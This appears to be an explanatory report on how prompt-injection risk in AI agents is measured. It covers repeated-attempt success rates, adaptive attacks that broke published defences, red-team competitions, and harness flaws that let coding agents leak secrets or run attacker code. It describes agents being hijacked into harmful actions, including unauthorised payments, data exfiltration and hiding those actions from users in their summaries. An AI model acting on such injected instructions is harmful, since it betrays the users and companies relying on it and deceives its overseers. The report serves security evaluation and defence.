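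If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.57 and k = 25, the chance of 25 failures in a row is less than one in a billion. The formula predicts a success rate of nearly 100%, but CAISI measured 80%.

The gap appears because 57% is an average over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose the five goals had single-attempt success rates of 90%, 90%, 60%, 45% and 0%, which average 57%. After 25 attempts, the first four are practically certain to succeed and the fifth is still at 0%, so the average is 80%. These rates are made up to fit, and CAISI's real ones may differ, but some such variation is needed to explain the result, because 80% would be next to impossible if the attempts were independent and all five goals were equally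 easy.

In general, the formula holds for a single case with its own p. Applying it to an average of several cases gives too high a result whenever the cases differ, because extra attempts add little where success is already likely. A later model shows the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's results on a benchmark of strong attacks from the security firm Gray Swan. The last column below adds the formula's prediction from the first attempt.

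| Attempts | Measured success rate | Predicted from 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula is nearly right at ten attempts but badly wrong at a hundred, because the attacks had still not succeeded in more than a third of the cases. VentureBeat reports a similar curve for Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface without safeguards, with the attack success rate rising from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th.

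The 4.7% figure far understates the risk from a persistent attacker, and the formula overstates it by implying that the attacker will eventually succeed in every case, at least if the attacker keeps doing the same thing. It is better to measure success after k attempts directly, with a k that suits the deployment. An email costs the fraudster almost nothing, so the invoice assistant's k depends mostly on whether anyone notices the failures. If the assistant reports each suspicious email to the clerk, the fraudster may get two or three tries before someone blocks the sender or warns the supplier, but if it quietly ignores them, the fraudster may get hundreds.

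Readers also have to check the denominator of a success rate. Anthropic has tested its browser agent with an adaptive attacker that gets 100 attempts in each environment, but it calculates the success rate as a share of all attacks. A rate of 1% could therefore mean that the attacker succeeded once in every environment, or repeatedly in a few and never in the rest.

Gray Swan tested Reflection's open-weight model Beam with an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts per scenario. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded. Reflection treats the second as a sign of whether a determined attacker can find at least one way in. In a group of tests that included indirect prompt injection, single attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could still succeed in most scenarios.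 Reflection warns against comparing models on these results, partly because Gray Swan had trained the injection attacker on Claude models.

### What zero successes can rule out

Some tests now end without a single successful attack. Reflection ran eleven models through its own versions of AgentDojo and AgentDyn, with 949 attacked episodes in the first and 560 in the second. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had an attack success rate of 0.0% on both. Reflection notes that this result covers only these episodes and does not imply a zero failure rate against other attacks or in other environments.

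A short calculation gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with such a result. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 949 episodes the bound is 0.32%, and for 560 it is 0.54%. (For the 43 attacks in Shaw's audit it would be 7%. Shaw's figure of 8.2% comes from a two-sided interval, which is a little wider.)

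The test hasn't ruled out a success rate of 0.32%. If each email had that chance of success, a fraudster who sent 200 of them would have a 47% chance of getting at least one through. To rule out a chance above 5% for 200 emails, the tester would need almost 12,000 trials without a success.

The bound also covers only attacks drawn in the same way as the ones in the test. Every attacked episode in Reflection's test used the same message template, which poses as the user, and Reflection says that the results measure resistance to this one fixed attack. The 949 episodes are therefore a fair-sized sample of the situations in which an agent might meet that message, but they cover only one of the messages an attacker might write. The episodes also aren't fully independent, because the benchmark repeatedly combines the same 97 user tasks with the same attacker goals, so the real bound is looser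 than 3/n even for this template.

Running more trials of the same kind would shrink 3/n without telling the accounts department anything about a differently worded email.

### Attacks made for the target

Changing the attacks had the largest effect on the results of CAISI's study. The strongest existing attack succeeded against the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then organised a red-teaming exercise, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

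The team developed its attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office workspace and measured the 81% on held-out tasks, so the figure does not come from fitting the attacks to the test cases. The attacks also worked in the other three environments, which they were not designed for. CAISI concluded that real attackers may succeed without detailed knowledge of the target environment. A fraudster targeting the invoice assistant could therefore buy access to the same model, practise in a simulated office of their own and only then write to the company.

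The upgraded model resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor, but a buyer who took 11% as the risk would have underestimated it by a factor of seven.

One model tested by one team could be an exception. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) ran the same kind of test on twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to keep attack success rates near zero. The researchers, many of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose the method they thought most likely to beat each defence, from automated searches to a competition with over 500 human participants. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Two of the twelve mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The table shows some of the results for prompt injection.

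| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay attention to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier screens text for attacks | Above 90% |
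| PIGuard | Also a classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences, and the MetaSecAlign paper had reported a 2% success rate. Readers of the original papers could not have told from these scores that PIGuard would hold up somewhat better than the others. Nasr and colleagues observe that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

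On a subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. A vendor who reports a low success rate for an automated adaptive attack has shown more than one who reused a fixed list of attacks, but people may still find attacks that the program missed.

These results have limits as a forecast. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power and, when they attacked classifiers, feedback that included the classifier's confidence score. The fraudster who writes to the invoice assistant may learn only whether money arrives. The researchers tested whether a defence could be broken and did not measure what resources an ordinary criminal would need to break it. They grant that classifiers have some practical value because they stop unsophisticated attacks. They also tested each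 defence in isolation, whereas a company may combine several with limits on what the agent can do.

The paper does show that a successful attack proves a defence can fail, while an unsuccessful one proves only that this attacker, with this budget, did not find a way. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust, and that in a good test the evaluators try as hard as possible to break the defence and fail. A score from an adaptive test is therefore evidence only if it comes with details of who attacked, what they knew and how long they tried.

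### Thousands of attacks, few ideas

Vendors sometimes respond to this worry by saying that their red team found and fixed thousands of successful attacks. That count is informative only if the attacks differ in ways that affect how the model processes them.

He, Wang and colleagues at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH tested whether a larger collection of successful attacks makes a better defence (*PIPETTE*, 2026). They used two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which both train a language model to write injections by rewarding it when one works. They ran each tool against two small open models on AgentDyn's 560 attack cases, retrained those models on the successful attacks, and then tested them against three attacks that were not used in the training.

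PISmith succeeded at least once against the model Qwen3-4B in 68.75% of the cases and collected 7,132 working attacks, compared with 33.39% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. But when Qwen3-4B was retrained on these collections, PISmith's larger one produced the more vulnerable model. The retraining used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agent for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's. The most successful of the three new attacks worked 47.5% of the time against the model trained on PISmith's collection and 27.5% of the time against the one trained on RL-Hammer's.

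PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings that the team tried, but most of the differences were small. Each rate comes from 40 test cases. The largest gap was 19 successes against 11, and the other three were one or two cases each, one of them in PISmith's favour. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* adds that the team picked these 40 cases because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen model, so the rates measure how the defences handle known weak spots. The results are good evidence that more successful attacks do not guarantee a better defence, but only weak evidence that they lead to a worse one.

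The explanation from He and colleagues is that each tool, once it found an injection that worked, kept rewording it. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. Two injections can share hardly any words and still influence the model in the same way.

To test this, the team had a language model describe how each successful injection diverted the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. An embedding model then turned each description into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar descriptions close together. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix X, the team looked for a small set of basic strategies D and a table of weights Γ that minimise

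½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

The first term is small when combinations of the basic strategies reproduce the descriptions well. The second penalises using many strategies at once, so each description becomes a mix of only a few. This method, called sparse dictionary learning, produces an inventory of the strategies in a collection. A language model then graded how well the inventory explained attacks from an unrelated source, and the team converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 1.

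If a tool kept finding new strategies, this score should have kept rising as its collection grew. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B. PISmith's score stagnated or drifted down after the first two of nine intervals. When He and colleagues changed the reward to favour successful attacks that the existing inventory could not explain, the score eventually reached about 0.60 and 0.77.

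The measurement depends heavily on language models, which both describe the attacks and grade the inventory. According to Help Net Security, nobody has yet checked the grades against human judgment. He et al. say only that a lack of distinct strategies is a likely reason for the gap. Still, the levelling-off in both tools fits the idea that thousands of successful attacks contained few separate discoveries.

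The same problem affects test sets. A benchmark with a thousand attacks can contain a thousand versions of ten ideas, and a model that has learned to resist those ten will score very well. Removing duplicates does not necessarily help. The competition described next removed them by comparing digital fingerprints of the texts, which catches exact copies but treats a message with one altered comma as new.

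### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Public competitions come closest to measuring what motivated people can do. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which Gray Swan ran with government institutes and AI developers, participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, excluding duplicates, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

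The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 in which an agent uses tools such as email or shopping systems, 15 with coding agents and 8 in which the agent operates a screen with mouse and keyboard. Each scenario starts in the middle of a conversation, with one place where the participant can insert text. The participant can see the conversation so far and knows which harmful action they must get the agent to take. In one scenario, the attack succeeds if an assistant checking for urgent emails marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary.

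In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the concealment. The site gave each participant the models under random names so that nobody could deliberately target a well-known one.

Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

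The denominator includes every attempt, even those that participants saw fail and never submitted for judging. Across all models, the rate is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

Requiring attacks to stay hidden also lowers the success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those its answer also passed the check for hiding the attack. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts. A fraudster would prefer that the clerk not find out, but an honest summary from the invoice assistant won't stop a payment the bank has already sent.

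Success per attempt is also very different from success per scenario. Excluding an introductory round, participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A determined attacker cares more about this per-scenario rate. The 35% is also a lower bound, because successes against every model kept coming at a roughly steady rate as attempts accumulated, with little sign that participants had run out of working attacks when the competition closed.

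Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to attacks within a single turn, since real attackers rarely see the agent's conversation or know its tools. This argument is sound for attackers' knowledge but less convincing for their skill and motivation. A small number of skilled participants produced a large share of the successes, and a fraudster who stands to gain more than a share of $40,000 could spend longer on one target. The researchers also caution against treating the rates as a measure of models' security in real deployments, because participants spread their effort unevenly. They add that even a low rate is a meaningful risk for agents that process thousands of outside inputs a day. Most of the models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have made some of them easier to attack.

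The attacks here also lacked variety. The researchers reduced more than 150,000 machine-generated descriptions to 27 strategies. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on 9 models.

According to Reflection, Gray Swan held further rounds of the competition in early 2026 and in April, June, July and August of that year, on scenarios such as data theft and unintended payments. A separate three-week contest offers rewards for attacks on agent products as companies ship them. Repeated rounds are the best solution so far to the problem of fixed test sets becoming outdated.

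### The newest scores

Developers now publish results of this kind in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 includes prompt injection among its tests of agentic safety. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that, on a Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker succeeds against Opus 5 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. For the earlier Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. Among other developers' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate within 15 attempts, at 16.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%.

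Reporting the result for 15 attempts is a clear improvement on a single rate, but an average across scenarios can still hide where a model fails. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes the benchmark as 1,130 attacks, with duplicates removed, in 28 scenarios. If the benchmark weights its scenarios equally, a model would average 2.0% whether it failed 2% of the time in every scenario or 56% of the time in one and never in the other 27. A company whose agent does the kind of work in that one scenario would need the scenario's own failure rate, which the average doesn't show.

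The attacks in such a benchmark are also written before the test starts. Fifteen attempts therefore simulate a fraudster who tries fifteen emails from a good existing collection, not one who studies how this particular model responds and writes a new email based on that.

Gray Swan has since started a public comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which it says it funds itself. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate for indirect prompt injection, 2.3% over 15 different attacks, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.5% and the Claude models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Neither report says whether the tracker uses the same attacks as the test in Anthropic's card, so Opus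 5's 2.0% can't be reliably compared with Argon's 2.3%.

The measured risk for Claude Opus 4.5 depends heavily on which figure is used. In the Arena, 0.5% of attacks against it succeeded, but participants broke it in 35% of scenarios. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate was 4.7% for one strong attack and 63% for a hundred. On most of these measures, it was the best or among the best models of its time.

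### What the rankings are good for

Despite these objections, the evidence mostly supports using benchmark scores to tell strong models from weak ones. A defender of benchmarks can argue that this is what most buyers need.

Attacks on the most vulnerable model in the Arena succeeded 17 times as often as attacks on the most robust one. If every attempt against a given model had the same chance of success, an attacker would need about 8 attempts for an even chance of breaking Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 138 for Claude Opus 4.5. If the invoice assistant ran on the more vulnerable model, a fraud could work in an afternoon, whereas on the more robust one somebody might notice the attempts first. The ranking of the models stayed largely stable during the competition, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between a model's attack success rate and the number of people who attacked it. General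 capability correlated only weakly with the attack success rate (−0.31), and the correlation was not statistically significant, so a buyer can't assume without testing that the most capable model is also the safest.

How attacks transfer between models also supports this. After the competition, the researchers tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* draws the same conclusion and says that comparative tests can help users understand the risks of the models they might adopt. So a robust model gives real protection against criminals who send the same text to thousands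 of companies, since much of what works elsewhere will fail on it. Someone who wants to beat it probably has to develop attacks against it or a model about as robust.

But the same asymmetry makes a low absolute score less reassuring. Most of the 2,679 attacks came from the less robust models, and such attacks rarely work on a robust one. Only 2.5% of the set, or about 67 attacks, succeeded against Opus 4.5. At least half of the 44 attacks that had beaten it in the competition worked again, so those 44, fewer than 2% of the set, accounted for about a third of its failures. If the set had included more attacks made for Opus 4.5, the success rate against it would have been higher, although it might well have kept its place in the ranking.

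Rankings can also change with the type of attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model in the Arena largely because of the scenarios with mouse and keyboard, where attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time. The rate was 8.9% in the scenarios with tools, which are closest to the invoice assistant. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports a test of 15 models whose ranking differed between single messages and longer conversations. Attacks succeeded less often against GPT-5.4 than against Claude Opus 4.6 in single messages (2.7% and 3.6%), but more often in conversations (24.7% and 16.2%). Cisco's tests seem to be more about users talking a model into something than about text hidden in an email, so they bear on the invoice assistant only indirectly. They still suggest that a buyer should look for a ranking based on attacks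 like the ones the deployment will face.

The accounts department can't decide from a ranking alone, even a suitable one, whether the assistant may schedule payments at all. It needs to know how likely a patient fraudster is to succeed against the model it has chosen. Going by the published scores, that chance could be anywhere from a fraction of a percent to more than half, depending on how many attempts the fraudster gets and how good the attacks are.

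## Why one model carries different risks in different systems

Even if the accounts department knew the exact chance that a hostile email would hijack its chosen model, it could not say how much money was at risk, because that depends on what the harness lets a hijacked model do. The third premise behind a certificate is that the tested system is the deployed one, and the fourth is that the result still holds after later changes. A vendor who tests a model and sells it to a thousand companies relies on both premises.

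### Two assistants with the same score

Take two invoice assistants built on the same model. Each receives 50 hostile messages a year, and each message has a 1% chance of hijacking the model. If the attempts are independent, both assistants have the same chance of at least one hijack in a year:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%

One of them, the summariser, can only read the inbox and write summaries for the clerk. The other, the payer, can also schedule payments. Suppose that a false summary wastes £50 of the clerk's time and that a redirected batch of weekly payments costs the company £40,000. Each assistant suffers 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 hijacks a year on average, so the expected annual losses are

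Summariser: 0.5 × £50 = £25

Payer: 0.5 × £40,000 = £20,000

The money figures are invented, but any plausible ones would give a large gap. Independence matters less than it might seem, because it doesn't affect the average number of hijacks. If all 50 messages were copies of one text that either always or never hijacked the model, the chance of at least one hijack would fall from 40% to 1%, but the average would still be 0.5.

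To close the gap by bringing the payer's expected loss down to £25, a better model would have to cut the attack success rate from 1% to one in 80,000. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 240,000 trials with no successful attack to support that figure. If the attacker could make only one payment per hijack, a rule in the harness that caps payments to new accounts at £50 would achieve the same reduction immediately, without more precise measurement of the model. A permission audit is used to find the greatest harm a full hijack could do, often called the blast radius.

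The £50 figure for the summariser also depends on the clerk checking bank details against the supplier register before paying. If the clerk trusts the summary instead, a false one can cost as much as a hijacked payment tool.

The software that displays an agent's output also affects its risk. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025), in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, tested an NVIDIA research assistant that writes reports and has only read-only search tools. In one scenario, the assistant followed planted instructions to include an image link containing the user's email address. If the display software loads the image automatically, it sends the address to whoever runs the image server, so an agent can leak data even if it has no tool for sending anything.

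### Permitted actions that add up to a leak

A list of permissions describes one action at a time, but an attacker can combine permitted actions. The invoice assistant is allowed to open files on the shared drive to find purchase orders, and to email suppliers to answer their questions. Suppose the drive also holds a file with the password for the company's bank portal. An attacker's email could leak the password through two permitted actions by getting the assistant to open that file and then send it to a supplier's address as "the reference sheet".

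To forbid this, the company needs a policy over whole action sequences. Let a run consist of the tool calls c₁, c₂, …, cₙ in order. Let R(c) = 1 if a call reads a confidential file and S(c) = 1 if it sends something outside the company. Then

a run violates the policy if R(cᵢ) = 1 and S(cⱼ) = 1 for some i < j

If an assistant opens a password file and then emails a supplier, it can leak the passwords. If it sends the email first, nothing leaks, even though the run contains the same two calls. A rule that checks each call separately has to allow both orders or forbid both, and it can forbid both only by banning either the file or the email.

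The sequence rule would also block harmless work, such as checking a price in a confidential contract and then emailing the supplier about a delivery date. A more precise rule would have to track whether anything from the contract ended up in the email. The rule also has to cover more than one run, because the assistant could copy the password into its notes in one run and send the notes in a later one.

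Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, describe a leak of this form on GitHub, where many developers store their code. The attacker posts a public bug report containing hidden instructions. The agent reads the report, opens private material that its access token covers, and publishes the contents in a proposed code change. The connection to GitHub did not require confirmation for each read, since the token already allowed reading, and such an agent is meant to publish proposed changes.

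A benchmark can detect leaks like this if it checks the state of the environment at the end of a run, as AgentDojo does. But it can only detect leaks that arise from combinations of the tools it includes. The invoice assistant's four tools form 12 ordered pairs. Adding a fifth tool, such as a shared calendar that suppliers can see, raises the total to 20, and tests of the original four tools don't cover the eight new pairs.

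### Safe decisions in a chain

Like tool calls, the many small decisions a harness makes about what to approve, publish or load can combine badly. In July 2026, the security company Novee described how such decisions had combined to cause leaks in coding agents from three large developers.

In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee, describes testing Anthropic's Claude Code Action, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI on the vendors' own code repositories. These agents can run in automated workflows where nobody checks each step. In outline, one part of a harness approved a command because it looked harmless, and another part published the command's output because publishing was the default. Each decision was reasonable alone, but together they could put secrets on a public page. According to Meged,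 prompt injection only delivered the attack in every case, and the vulnerabilities lay in how the harness made trust decisions and passed them on.

The failures differed by vendor. Anthropic's pipeline exposed secrets. In Google's, the harness did not enforce a restriction the operator had set. In OpenAI's, one stage of a workflow could write content to a shared workspace that the next stage treated as trusted. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that a single untrusted bug report on GitHub could be enough to compromise a workflow.

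Novee sells automated security testing, so it benefits from alarming results, but the vendors' responses support part of its account. Anthropic paid Meged bounties over several rounds of findings. Google published an advisory, *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), in the GitHub Advisory Database. It credits Meged and a researcher at another company and has a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible. It explains that earlier versions of Gemini CLI, when running unattended, automatically trusted configuration files in their working folder, which could contain files submitted by a stranger. In a mode that skips approvals, those versions also ignored an operator's detailed list of permitted commands.

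Mitchell (2026) reports in *Novee to reveal AI agent & Java flaws at Black Hat* that one of the routes into Gemini CLI worked before the model received its first prompt. Even a model that resisted every injection in every benchmark would not have blocked that route.

Other researchers have found similar gaps. Microsoft (2026) reported that Claude Code's GitHub Action could strip secrets from the environment in which it ran commands, but that this protection did not cover its file-reading tool. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* describes a flaw in Claude Code, which had pre-approved all of Hugging Face's site for web requests. Anyone can host files there, so an attacker who got text into a session could send data out through requests to that site. Red Hat rates the flaw 5.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rates it 9.1, because they disagree about how hard the attack is and what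 it can damage. Red Hat notes that such scores depend on factors such as the version and how a vendor builds the product.

A buyer may have trouble finding out what the harness does. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) found that widely used agents often do not disclose which sources they load into the prompt, when they load them, or what role they assign to each. These roles matter because strengthening a model's preference for the user's instructions over a web page's only helps if the harness labels the two correctly. The same paper showed that text from a low-priority source, such as a web page, could be saved in a memory or configuration file and later loaded with a higher priority. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) tried similar attacks on six coding-agent harnesses, and all six were vulnerable.

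For the invoice assistant, the equivalent might be a nightly program that updates the supplier register from notes the assistant has written. The company could forbid payments to unregistered accounts, test the rule and find that it works. A fraudster could still get around the rule by getting a new account number into the notes, because the program would then add it to the register.

### One model under several configurations

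The clearest evidence that configuration matters comes from tests that change one thing while keeping the model and tasks the same. The password manager company 1Password ran such a test, in which the one change was a short text file.

1Password's benchmark, the Security Comprehension and Awareness Measure (SCAM), gives an agent an inbox, a password vault and an ordinary office task containing a trap, such as a link to a fake login page. It mostly tests whether an agent acts unsafely on its own, not whether hidden instructions can redirect it. Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials* reports results for eight models in 30 scenarios, each run three times. Safety scores ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Opus 4.6, and every model made at least one critical error in every run, such as typing a real password into a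 fake page.

1Password then gave each model a short document on how to assess risk during routine work. All eight improved, and the gap between them narrowed. Four models, including all three Claude models, made no critical errors in repeated runs. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to forward meeting notes that had passwords buried in them. Without the document, every model forwarded the notes without a warning. With it, six of the eight reliably refused, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still failed every time.

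1Password wrote both the test and the document, so the document may work better against these traps than against others. The models tested are also no longer the newest. But the experiment leaves little doubt that the same model can score quite differently depending on whether the deploying company includes a page of text.

Anthropic tests its browser agents with different safeguards around the model. The system card for Claude Opus 5 describes 129 test environments in which professional red-teamers' attacks always reach the agent and the attacker gets ten attempts. Anthropic ran the models in the harness of Claude Cowork, one of its products, first without added safeguards and then in "auto mode". In auto mode, detectors inspect the content that tools return, and a separate classifier blocks dangerous actions.

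| Model, with extended thinking | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |

Mythos 5 went from failing in more than half of the scenarios to failing in none, with no change to the model. The two figures for Opus 5, 3.70% and zero, are both accurate but describe different configurations of Cowork. The 3.70% is for Cowork without safeguards, which Anthropic says is never how the product runs, and the zero is for its safest configuration. A company that runs Opus 5 in its own harness won't automatically get either result.

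A safeguard can be less effective in one system than in another. In Anthropic's coding tests, Opus 5 failed in 13 of 40 scenarios without the detectors and 4 with them. Mythos 5 failed in 8 without them and 11 with them, although a slightly smaller share of attack attempts succeeded. Some of that may be chance, but the detectors clearly helped Mythos 5 less in coding than auto mode did in the browser.

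### The same model in a different place

The type of work also changes the risk. Anthropic tested its models on coding, operating a screen with mouse and keyboard, and using a browser, as well as on the Gray Swan benchmark of existing attacks. The figures below are for models with extended thinking, and those in the last three columns are for models without added safeguards.

| Model | Existing attacks, success within 15 attempts | Coding, share of attempts | Mouse and keyboard, share of attempts | Browser, share of attempts |
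|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

Sonnet 5 ranked last of the three models on the benchmark of existing attacks but did best in both the coding and browser tests. Mythos 5 was slightly more robust than Opus 5 in coding but eight times as easy to attack in the browser.

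These columns come from different tests, so the jump from 0.45% to 29.7% for Mythos 5 doesn't measure the effect of the browser alone. In the coding test, an automated attacker trained against earlier models made 200 attempts per scenario. In the browser test, people wrote the attacks. Comparisons within a column are more reliable, although some attacks may have suited one model's weaknesses, as can also happen in the real world. VentureBeat reports a larger gap for the older Claude Opus 4.6. No attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but the chance of a breach within 200 attempts through a graphical interface was 57.1%, even with safeguards on.

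Risks also differ within a single system. The research assistant that Ghosh and colleagues studied works in fixed stages. It searches documents and the web, summarises what it finds, refines the summary and formats a final report. The same model writes the text at each stage. Planting a poisoned document is an inefficient way to test such a system, because a failed attack might only mean that the search never returned the document. So the team inserted attack text directly into the search results or the user's request, and measured its effect after each of three stages.

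The study used 22 attack scenarios with 21 attacks each and ran every attack five times, which gave 2,310 runs and 6,930 risk scores. Each score ranges from 0 (the attack had no effect) to 1 (it fully succeeded).

| Where the attack entered | Mean risk after the first summary | Mean risk in the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| The user's own request | 0.42 | 0.44 |

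Rewriting the report tended to remove instructions hidden in the sources. It did not reduce the risk from users who asked for harmful content, presumably because each stage still followed the user's request. Testing only the first stage would have made the risk from poisoned sources look more than twice as high. A company could just as easily underestimate the risk if it copied this system's model and prompts, skipped the later stages to save money, and relied on the full system's test results.

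In all but three of the 22 scenarios, though, at least one run succeeded. The team then instructed the final stage not to include unrelated links or phrases, and tested the agent again on four of the scenarios where it had been weakest. The mean risk roughly halved, but at least one attack in each of the four still scored the maximum of 1.0. A language model did much of the scoring, and its scores exactly matched those of human graders on 76.8% of 99 sampled outputs, so small differences between scores mean little, but the fall from 0.38 to 0.17 is not small.

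### When good behaviour in chat doesn't transfer

Buyers sometimes take a model's general safety record as a sign of how it will behave as an agent. Help Net Security's *AI agents break rules in unexpected ways* describes ASTRA, a framework that the business software company Intuit used to test that assumption. ASTRA has ten simulated agents, including a coding assistant, a printer manager and a delivery drone. Each has its own tools and list of things it must not do. The attacks come from users and from text hidden in tool outputs.

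The researchers scored thirteen open models on how well they kept to these rules. The best reached about 0.88 or 0.89, while a few of the smallest scored below 0.40. Size was a poor predictor of score overall, since some small models did well and some large ones did badly. The scores had a weak negative correlation with the models' resistance to jailbreaks.

With only thirteen models, chance is a plausible explanation for any correlation weaker than about 0.55 in either direction. The result therefore gives no good reason to think that training against jailbreaks makes agents worse. Itay Hazan, a co-author, suspects that heavy training on one kind of safety can degrade another, but he calls this only an assumption and points out that some models did badly at both. The result does undermine the use of jailbreak scores as a substitute for agent tests. Even a benchmark of rule-following in chat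 correlated only moderately with ASTRA's scores.

Jason Meller, 1Password's vice-president of product, says that every frontier model can identify a phishing page when asked, yet the same models entered real passwords into one while doing routine work. Similarly, a model may recognise a fraudulent invoice when asked about it but still pay it when its prompt contains forty other emails.

### Changes after the test

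If an accounts department tests its own assistant, with its own tools and rules, the result describes the assistant only as it was on the day of the test. Ghosh and colleagues warn that updates to models, tools and code can make a risk assessment obsolete soon after completion.

Some of these updates arrive without a decision by the deploying company. According to Google's advisory, the GitHub version of Gemini CLI runs the latest release by default, so most users got the fix automatically. But the fix also changed which folders the agent trusted and how it enforced its list of permitted commands, and Google warned that some existing workflows might fail silently until their owners adapted them. An owner could quickly restore the old behaviour by declaring the folder trusted, but this would reopen the vulnerability if the workflow handled input from strangers.

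A changed default can have a similar effect. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). A company that had tested Claude Code under the old default and never changed the setting was then running a configuration it had not tested. Anthropic's Cat Wu had told Willison that Anthropic had "pretty much mitigated every attack". The security researcher Johann Rehberger later asked Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to summarise a web page, and got it to execute an attacker's code in up to 80% of his attempts, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

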